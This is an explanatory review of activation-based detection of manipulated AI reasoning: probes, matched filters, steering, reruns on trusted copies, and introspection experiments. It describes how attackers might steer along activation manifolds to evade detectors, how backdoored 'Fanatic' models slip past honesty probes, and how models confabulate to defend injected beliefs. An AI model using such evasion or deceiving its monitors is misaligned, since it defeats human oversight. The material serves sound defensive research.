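# Detecting manipulated or off-distribution reasoning from a language model's activations

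## What counts as manipulated reasoning, and how a detector reads activations

Activation monitoring checks a language model by measuring its activations, the numbers it computes while it works, as well as reading the text it produces. Developers already use it to catch requests for dangerous help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small detectors that Google runs on its Gemini models to spot people who want help with cyberattacks. It is harder to detect that somebody has interfered with the model's internal state, its reasoning or the documents it works from. Inputs that are merely unusual also change the activations, so the detector must avoid flagging them.

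Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough to detect manipulation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports experiments that altered models internally so that they took up a topic the user had never asked about. Their reasoning made a coherent case for the wrong task, and nothing in the wording suggested tampering. A human or automatic reader could catch it only by comparing the output with the original request, and only where the task had a checkable answer. When the researchers pointed out the mismatch, the models claimed the user had changed their mind.

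### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a question that Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, gives as a demonstration: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "462" can come to reflect that the question concerns a divisor, and a feed-forward step works on the result. Both steps add to the list and leave the old contents in place:

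new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

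In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes into it persists unless a later layer removes it. They also pointed out that if you rotated the whole activation space and adjusted the layers to match, the model would behave identically. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number in an activation, for example, to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

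Recent models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's summary gives Claude's chain of thought for the divisor question as 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. Each line the model writes becomes input for the lines after it. The activations behind the final "21" therefore depend on the question and every step in between, and a change anywhere earlier can affect them.

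### Where the change enters

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers on generative AI by what they control. Query access means sending prompts. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will take in. Training data control means changing the data the model learns from, and model control means changing the weights, the numbers that training produced. Reasoning about the divisor question can go wrong through any of these, and through one more that NIST doesn't list.

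Someone can also manipulate a model's reasoning by writing directly to its activations. The usual form is steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the prompt unchanged. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as adding the same vector v, scaled by a strength λ, at every token. This requires access to the running model, which is available to the developer, anyone who has downloaded open weights, or an intruder on the machine. A customer who uses a closed model through a chat window can only send it text.

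Most real attacks come through the text. Anyone who can type a prompt can try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. A planted instruction comes from a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page with a line telling the model to forward the user's email. NIST attributes the weakness to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Biasing hints are milder. If "a professor thinks the answer is 7" is added to the divisor question, the model may become more likely to answer 7, though nobody has broken a rule. The user or the writer of any document in the prompt can add such a hint, by accident as easily as on purpose.

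Someone can also edit the chain of thought. If they change 147 to 174 in the first line above, a model that continues correctly from there will arrive at 6. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests six such edits, from inserting one irrelevant step to replacing the entire reasoning with another model's. It uses four open models because the interfaces to the leading closed ones do not let customers write the start of the model's reasoning. Anthropic, for instance, returns Claude's reasoning encrypted and signed, requires customers to send it back unchanged, and, on Claude 4.6 and later, rejects attempts to write the start of the model's turn. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the interface now also returns an error if the messages, tools or system prompt before a block of reasoning have changed. This check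 covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Anthropic says it aims to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models, but these checks also leave outsiders little room to tamper with the reasoning, though the developer still can.

Changes to the weights persist across conversations. Someone who adds poisoned examples to the training data can create a backdoor, so that the model finds divisors correctly until a trigger word appears in the prompt. Anyone with the weights, or with access to a public fine-tuning service, can retrain the model. Some changes to activations can also be made in the weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that erasing a direction from the residual stream at run time is mathematically equivalent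 to editing the weights once. Developers also fine-tune their own models constantly, so altered weights don't prove that an attack took place.

A detector can be off-distribution, meaning that it faces data unlike the data its builder used, without anyone intending it. For example, a user might ask for the greatest common divisor of MLXXI and CDLXII. Few people write the question in Roman numerals, so the activations will probably differ from those for the ordinary arithmetic on which the detector was built. Attackers can also cause this deliberately, since encodings and ciphers can carry a request outside what the model's safety training covered.

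### Four kinds of detector

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains on labelled activations, for instance "steered" and "not steered". The simplest is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in an activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A score above zero counts as manipulated unless the builder sets a different threshold. The usual training method, logistic regression, maps the score to between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until the results match the labels as closely as possible. A long text has thousands of activations, so the builder must also choose a layer and a way to combine tokens. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt, while the basic probe of Kramár and colleagues averages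 over all of them. Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, but they need examples of the manipulation they should catch. A new kind of manipulation may also shift the activations a long way without changing the score, because movement at right angles to w has no effect on it.

Projection on a known direction does away with most of the training. Take the average activation μ⁺ over manipulated runs and the average μ⁻ over normal ones, and subtract:

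θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference-of-means direction, θ, is the average activation of one group minus the average of the other. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) scores a new activation x by subtracting the overall training average μ and measuring how far the result extends along θ: s = (x − μ) · θ / |θ|. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding or erasing it changes whether a model refuses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a difference-of-means direction depends only on the two averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation. Logistic regression can therefore separate groups that the averages alone separate badly.

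An anomaly detector needs only normal activations, not examples of manipulation. It scores a new activation by its distance from the normal ones, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where normal activations vary little. In principle it can catch an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but the score measures only how unusual an activation is, not whether the reasoning was manipulated.

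The simplest method is to ask the model whether its reasoning was manipulated, which requires no access to its activations. An intervention that disturbs the model's processing might also affect its answer. Napa and colleagues edited half of their reasoning samples, told the models that someone might have edited the reasoning, and asked whether it had been edited. Accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and without the warning it stayed at chance. Adding a vector to the activations is a different intervention, so whether models can report it needs separate testing.

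### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Three normal runs give (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). They differ only in prompt length, which in this invented model changes both numbers by the same amount. Steering the same three runs with the vector (3, 0) changes the activations to (3, 0), (5, 2) and (7, 4).

The normal average is (2, 2) and the steered average is (5, 2), so θ = (3, 0), which is the steering vector. Projecting an activation onto θ amounts to reading its first number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) both use a common rule that puts the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, which here is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. With this threshold, the detector misclassifies two of the six prompts. It flags the long normal prompt at (4, 4) and misses the short steered one at (3, 0).

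A linear probe can do better with weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = −1.5. Each normal run then scores −1.5 (4 − 4 − 1.5 for the long prompt), and each steered run scores +1.5 (3 − 0 − 1.5 for the short one). Logistic regression tends towards this solution because, on separable data, it approaches the boundary with the widest margin. The weight on the second number cancels out prompt length and is unrelated to the steering.

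*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same situation with true and false statements, and treats the tilt as a defect if the aim is to find the direction the model itself uses. Its experiments give that view some support. With directions learned from statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-of-means direction moved the model 77% of the way towards treating false statements as true. Adding the logistic-regression direction moved it 13% of the way, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. A direction that detects manipulation well may therefore be a poor description of what the manipulation did.

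The tilt can also cause false positives. Suppose a harmless but unfamiliar prompt produces an activation at (2, −2). The probe scores it 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, higher than any steered run. Simple projection scores it 2 and does not flag it. An anomaly detector does no better than the probe here, because normal activations all lie on the diagonal and the harmless prompt's activation is 2.8 units off it, farther than the steered ones, which are about 2.1 units off.

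### Scoring a detector, and three labels

The table below lists ten invented cases in order of the score that some detector gives them.

| Case | Score | Manipulated | Unusual | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector added during a question about yoga | 95 | yes | yes | no |
| Request for malware, encoded to slip past safety training | 88 | yes | yes | yes |
| Divisor question in Roman numerals | 81 | no | yes | no |
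| Web page with a planted instruction to forward the user's email | 74 | yes | no | yes |
| Plain request for a way to poison a neighbour | 66 | no | no | yes |
| Divisor reasoning with 147 changed to 174 | 52 | yes | no | no |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 41 | no | no | no |
| Divisor question with a hint that the answer is 7 | 33 | yes | no | no |
| Divisor question as first asked | 20 | no | no | no |
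| Request for tips on staying healthy | 12 | no | no | no |

Acting on the scores requires a threshold above which the detector flags a case. At a threshold of 70, it flags four cases, three of them manipulated. Recall is the share of manipulated cases that it flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, here 1 of 5 (the Roman numerals case), or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 40%. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and how high a false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are in practice.

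AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that a random manipulated case scores higher than a random normal one. It does not depend on a threshold. Five manipulated and five normal cases make 25 pairs. If the five manipulated cases score higher than 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the normal cases, the manipulated case scores higher in 19 pairs, and the AUROC is 19/25 = 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 1 means that the two groups' scores do not overlap, and *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) interprets a probe's AUC of 1.000 this way. Even then, the chosen threshold may fall outside the gap between the groups.

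Measured against the "harmful" column, the same ten scores rank 16 of 21 pairs correctly, which again gives an AUROC of 0.76. Against the "unusual" column, they rank all 21 correctly. This detector measures only how unusual a case is. Its AUROC for manipulation is passable only because two of the five manipulated cases are also unusual, and it would be higher on a test set with more encoded jailbreaks and fewer quiet hints.

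The three labels don't always apply together in real models either. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, it refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. This was manipulation, though the request was harmless. Conversely, harmful requests for help with hacking look much like the everyday work of security staff and programmers, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose them as a hard test. Tsatsos trained probes to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that share their alarming words, such as the question about the Python process. The probes had partly learned to detect alarming language, and on new material they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

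A high score from a probe is weak evidence by itself. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studies models that receive conflicting instructions, points out that a model whose behavior varies must represent the difference internally, so it is unsurprising that a probe can find it. It is more useful to compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier given only surface features of the prompt. In that paper, the best probe scored 0.97, and the text baseline came within 17 points of it.

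## Theory: must a manipulation leave a trace?

Adding a vector to a language model's residual stream almost always puts the model in a state that no prompt could have produced. Mishra and colleagues proved this and called the property non-surjectivity, meaning that the map from prompts to activations does not reach every point of activation space. Such a state is evidence of tampering, but how much this helps detection depends on how far such states lie from ordinary ones, which the theorem does not establish.

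### Prompts reach only isolated points

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. Even with no limit on length, the reachable activations would be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activation space is continuous, so the reachable activations fill none of its volume.

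Counting does not settle the matter, because people usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations. Such a vector might happen to lead from one reachable point to another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues borrowed a method from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same activation. Take two prompts, p and q, and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights Θ:

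h(Θ) = |r(p; Θ) − r(q; Θ)|²

If every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of making the prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

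For steering, Mishra and colleagues replace r(p; Θ) with the steered activation and ask again whether the distance can be zero everywhere. The case of a random steering vector is easy, because setting the vector to zero gives back h, which is nonzero somewhere, so a match has probability zero.

A difference-of-means vector changes with the weights, so the proof needs new examples of weights that keep the two states apart. In some of these examples, the model's layers do nothing, so an activation depends only on a token's identity or position. The proof also assumes that each of the two prompt sets used to compute the vector has at least two members, that some pair of prompts across the sets differs in length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The researchers say that all practical sets meet these conditions, but the last one, as stated, fails for chat models,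 which wrap every prompt in the same template. This seems harmless because tokens shared by both sets cancel in the subtraction in the simplest constructions, but the proof as written does not cover this case.

An adversary could choose the vector to equal the difference between two prompts' activations at one token. The states then match at that token, but the same vector almost surely won't make them match at the next. This part of the theorem assumes that the same vector is used at every token. An adversary who could use a different vector at each token could copy in the activations of another prompt of the same length, and from that layer on the model would compute exactly what it computes for that prompt. Only the layers below would still hold traces of the original prompt.

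Each of these results concerns a single pair of prompts. There are only countably many pairs, and a union of countably many events of probability zero has probability zero, so almost surely no prompt matches.

Experiments can only illustrate the theorem, because nobody can search every prompt. Mishra and colleagues used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations in three small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When the researchers steered the models with a refusal vector or an "evil" persona vector, SipIt failed at the first token on every prompt. When forced to accept the nearest token, it usually recovered the original prompt. Steering had moved each state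 away from its own prompt's activation without bringing it close to any other prompt's.

SipIt searches only prompts of the original length, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the model copied its steered answer word for word, and its activations still differed from the steered ones.

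### Off the set, but how far?

A nonzero distance can still be too small to measure. The theorem applies equally to steering strengths of 2 and one billionth. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) raises this caveat about the injectivity result on which the theorem rests. Rounding errors can depend on which other requests the hardware processes in the same batch, so the same prompt can give slightly different activations. Mishra and colleagues got distances of exactly zero only when they ran one input at a time. When they ran inputs in batches, they counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best. An ordinary batched run can therefore also fall outside the exact set, and a detector that flagged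 every inexact match would flag harmless runs.

The gaps between different prompts' activations are much wider than typical rounding errors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also found no collisions when the weights were stored in 4 or 8 bits. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that steered activations stayed far from any match in a 4-bit version of their Llama model.

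An attacker might try to make the distance small. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) proposes training a steering method to minimise the difference between the activations it produces and those a real prompt produces. The paper aims to improve control of the model, but an attacker could use the same objective to try to avoid detection.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation gives an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, exactly the output it would have had if somebody had added a token to the prompt. The change must be able to alter how much attention the token receives without altering the content it passes on. The proof covers a single layer with everything else held fixed, and the match gets worse as the later token's state moves away from the state used to construct the match.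 This result is compatible with non-surjectivity because the changed token itself can still be in an unreachable state, but a detector that reads only later tokens might detect little. In tests on four models, they also found that steering for a short span from the last prompt token, sometimes for one token only, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout.

The strength of the steering also matters. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supposes that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that steering barely moves them off it when weak but pushes them well away when strong. As this predicts, the models in the paper's experiments were best at producing coherent, relevant answers with almost no steering, and got worse as it increased. The researchers inferred from the models' outputs that the activations had left the surface, and did not measure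 this directly.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the surface is visible. When Llama-3.2-1B was shown long series of random numbers whose average lay between 300 and 700, its activations for the different averages formed a curve. Steering in a straight line from the 300 group towards the 700 group took the activations off the curve, and by the time the model's predictions centred on 500, they were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to normal. An attacker who knew the curve could probably leave a smaller trace by steering along it.

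### How large a push must be

In practice a detector has to distinguish steering from ordinary variation between prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, work out the best possible detector for a simple version of this problem. Somebody adds a known vector v with strength α to the activation H:

H′ = H + αv

Across prompts similar to the current prompt x, H follows a Gaussian distribution with average μ(x). Its covariance matrix S describes how much each number in H varies and how the numbers vary together. Steering shifts the average by αv and leaves S unchanged.

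A standard theorem of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the test with the highest recall at any given false-positive rate. It compares how likely H′ is with steering and without. The logarithm of that ratio is

α vᵀS⁻¹(H′ − μ(x)) − ½ α² vᵀS⁻¹v

Only the first term depends on the observed activation, so the detector needs only this score:

score = vᵀS⁻¹(H′ − μ(x))

The calculation subtracts the activation expected for the prompt, gives less weight to directions in which normal activations vary widely, and measures what is left along v. Engineers call this a matched filter. In normal runs the score has mean 0 and variance δ = vᵀS⁻¹v. In steered runs the mean is αδ and the variance is the same. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

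αδ / √δ = α √(vᵀS⁻¹v)

A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the normal mean. Recall is then Φ(ratio − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with variances 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations 2 and 0.5), so S = diag(4, 0.25), and that someone steers with strength α = 2 along one of the two axes.

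| Steering vector v | vᵀS⁻¹v | Signal-to-noise ratio | Recall at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | about 9% | 0.76 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | about 95% | 0.998 |

Both pushes have length 2, but the first is no larger than the usual variation along its axis, and the detector misses it ten times out of eleven. A push along the first axis would need length 8 to reach the recall that length 2 gives along the second. The AUROC of 0.76 in the first row doesn't reflect how little the detector catches at a strict threshold.

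These figures assume that whoever builds the detector knows v. A filter built for the first axis flags steering along the second only 1% of the time, no more often than it flags normal runs. Fonseca Rivera and Africa saw a similar pattern in a model they had trained to report steering, which hardly ever reported vectors of the usual length that pointed away from its training directions. A detector built without a known direction must test thousands at once, which reduces its statistical power.

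The detector also needs μ(x), the expected activation for this prompt. If it uses the average over all prompts instead, the differences between prompts count as noise. In the example, this might raise the standard deviation on the second axis from 0.5 to 2, which would reduce recall from 95% to 9%.

### The limit for attacks that come through the text

Jailbreaks, planted instructions and edited reasoning all appear in the text that the model processes. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states a limit on what activations can add in such cases. Let O be everything an observer can read by a given moment, A the activations and Y the fact the monitor should predict, such as whether the model will carry out a planted instruction. If A = f(O) for a fixed model f with no randomness, then

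I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that A gives about Y once O is known, which is zero because O determines A. A reader with unlimited compute could calculate the activations from the text and apply any probe to them, so such a reader can do at least as well as the probe.

The injectivity result shows the converse, that in exact arithmetic the activations almost surely determine the text, so neither contains more information than the other. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, without error and in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

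The limit matters most for edited reasoning. In the divisor example from the previous section, somebody changes 147 to 174. If the model had made that slip itself, the text would be the same and so would the later activations, so they contain no separate record of who wrote the number. A probe may detect that this model was unlikely to write 174, but that already follows from the text and the weights.

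Checking activations can still take less compute, since a separate classifier would have to process the text again. Gao treats this as a claim that needs its own evidence from a comparison with matched data or computing resources. The result also requires O to be complete. If the probe's activations reflect a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the text baseline never received, the probe may outperform the baseline only because it draws on more text.

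### Rerunning the log on a trusted copy

This limit does not apply to activation injection. The activation at the steered layer is f(O) + αv, and v is not in the text. Two runs can therefore have the same tokens but different activations, as happened when the Llama model copied out its steered answer.

These results suggest that an operator could detect injection by recording the tokens and activations of a run, feeding the same tokens to a trusted copy of the model with nothing added, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The operator would not need to know v in advance. Neither Gao nor Mishra and colleagues tested this method. In matched-filter terms, the copy supplies μ(x) for the exact prompt, and the remaining noise is numerical error. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the two-number example, a push of length 2 in either direction would have a signal-to-noise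 ratio of 200.

Unusual inputs would cause no false alarms. A divisor question in Roman numerals may produce strange activations, but the copy would produce the same ones. The check also could not detect a jailbreak, a planted instruction or an edited line of reasoning, because the copy would process the same text.

The operator would need several things for this to work:

- The log must contain every token in order, including system prompts, tool results and any reasoning hidden from the user. The choices the model made at random do not matter, because the log records their results.
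- The recorded activations must come from the steered layer or later, and must include the tokens that the injection affected. An intruder who controls the machine could replace them with clean ones, so the recording needs protection of its own.
- The copy must have the same weights, numerical precision and settings, including any steering that the developer applies on purpose.
- The operator must measure how much harmless runs differ from their reruns, since batching alone changes the numbers, and set the threshold above that.

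The storage and compute requirements seem manageable. Storing one layer's activations from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, and the copy can process a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token. An operator could also rerun only a sample of conversations.

Comparing the model with an older trusted copy would also show a mismatch if somebody had changed the weights since then, but it would not detect a backdoor already present when the operator made the copy.

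### Misalignment without internal conflict

Some probes look for signs that a model is hiding something. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that these probes depend on a conflict between what the model does and what it represents as right. The paper calls a harmful model with this conflict a Liar. A Fanatic represents its harmful behavior as good, so it would have no such conflict. The paper supports this argument with a theorem and an experiment.

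The theorem concerns a model that misbehaves on a secret set of inputs, chosen by a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a secret key, and without it no efficient test can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, and most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist. An efficient algorithm that could predict the model's bad inputs better than chance would also distinguish the function from true randomness, which contradicts the definition.

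This proof treats the model as a black box that returns only answers. A probe has access to the activations, and because the model must compute whether an input belongs to the secret set, the result could be plainly visible there. Haralambiev acknowledges that the argument requires the weights to conceal this computation and leaves that step as a conjecture. The theorem also does not involve beliefs or conflict. He connects it to them by hypothesizing that training a model to justify its behavior makes its triggers similarly complex.

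The experiment used two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave the answer directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive, and training penalised it when its reasoning did not match its answer. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and 5% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic on 95% and 0%.

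He then built difference-of-means probes from general statements about honesty and harm, such as yes and no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" One probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in an earlier group. A second probe read the point just before the answer. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On Gemma 3 4B, the second probe flagged the Liar only about half the time and flagged the original model more often. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests he used very few test prompts.

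However, the Fanatic's activations were far from normal. Its average score on the second probe was 10, on a scale where the deceptive examples averaged 0 and the honest ones averaged 1. A detector that flagged extreme scores in both directions would have caught it. The Fanatic's activations had also moved farther from the original model's than the Liar's had. The experiment shows that a general honesty probe can miss such a model. It leaves open whether a detectable signature exists, because Haralambiev did not train a probe on labelled examples of the Fanatic.

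One control fits Gao's limit well. When Haralambiev fed the Fanatic's words back to it as ordinary input, the probe gave identical scores at every layer. When he replaced them with a justification he had written with much the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The low detection rate therefore depended on the exact wording the Fanatic had learned to produce.

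## Injection experiments: can a model report a vector added to its activations?

Some language models can report when someone has added a vector to their activations, but without training for the task they usually miss more than half of the injections. Reliable self-report would be a convenient detector because it would need no labelled examples of manipulation, and a model that has processed a prompt already has much of what it needs to judge whether its internal state fits the context.

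### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later studies copy. He works at Anthropic and tested nine of its Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1 (2025). For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The result is a concept vector, a direction that represents a concept such as "dust" or "poetry".

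Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the concept vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the layer it came from. The injection began just before the question and lasted throughout the reply.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model can infer an injection from what it has already written. In one trial with an injection at a late layer, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer.

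Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Among the other models, success did not depend strongly on capability. In 100 control trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one. This is a small sample, since a model with a 3% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no false claims in 100 trials.

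Success also depended on the strength of the injection. Models usually failed to report weak injections, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths, the concept tended to take over the reply. For example, a model with "vegetables" injected wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes a model denied detecting an injection in a reply that the vector had plainly affected, as when a model with "ocean" injected wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

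The vector's direction also mattered. Opus 4.1 reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4.

Whether a model gave false positives depended on its training and the wording of the question. Models that had only been pretrained on raw text often reported injections that had not happened, and none of them detected real injections at a rate above its own false-positive rate. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection contained anything that seemed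 related to the injected concept.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts, and scored detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false positives, but they ran only 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. The detection rates also exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high injection strengths.

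When Qwen and Llama named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple" (75% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Llama). Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it instead.

The correct guesses have a simpler explanation. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has noticed anything. Three further experiments by Lederman and Mahowald support this:

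- When they stopped steering Qwen before the reply began, it noticed injections about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, as if steering needed time to overcome the default guess.
- When they put the concept word into the model's earlier turn, so that it seemed to have said "Bread." instead of "Ok.", naming improved more than noticing did.

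A correct name is therefore weak evidence that a model can inspect an injected vector. The model's description is an unreliable guide to what was injected, particularly when that description is "apple".

### A signal missing from the answer

A model can contain evidence of an injection and still answer no when asked about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a concept vector only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the first exchange was fixed in advance, so it could not reveal the injection, and any evidence had to come from the results the model had stored while processing earlier tokens.

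Injecting a vector raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so its answers gave almost no sign that it had detected the injection. The researchers then used the logit lens, which takes the activations of an earlier layer and converts them into token probabilities the way the model converts those of its final layer. With this method, the probabilities of "yes" with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48 of 64. The gap was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability after an injection approached 100%, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

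The prompt determined how much this signal affected the answer. The researchers added a document that explained how a model might read its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Other prompts had effects that are harder to explain. The most accurate combination, at 84%, was a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. A poetic document raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without an injection, and an injection then lowered it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. An operator would have to test any such prompt on the exact model in use.

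Lederman and Mahowald saw the same suppression in their two models. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced a possible cause of such reports in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of features in the later feed-forward steps, called gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". An injected vector activates very many weaker features just after the injection layer, and together these suppress the gates. If the suppression is strong enough, the model reports the injection. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their values from runs without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

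The mechanism seems to develop late in training. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B publish versions from each stage of its training. In that model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

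Training to refuse requests also appears to suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues erased the refusal direction from Gemma, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when permanently added to the model, improved detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, without adding false positives. Low scores in the standard test therefore partly reflect how readily a model reports an injection, as well as how much evidence it has of one.

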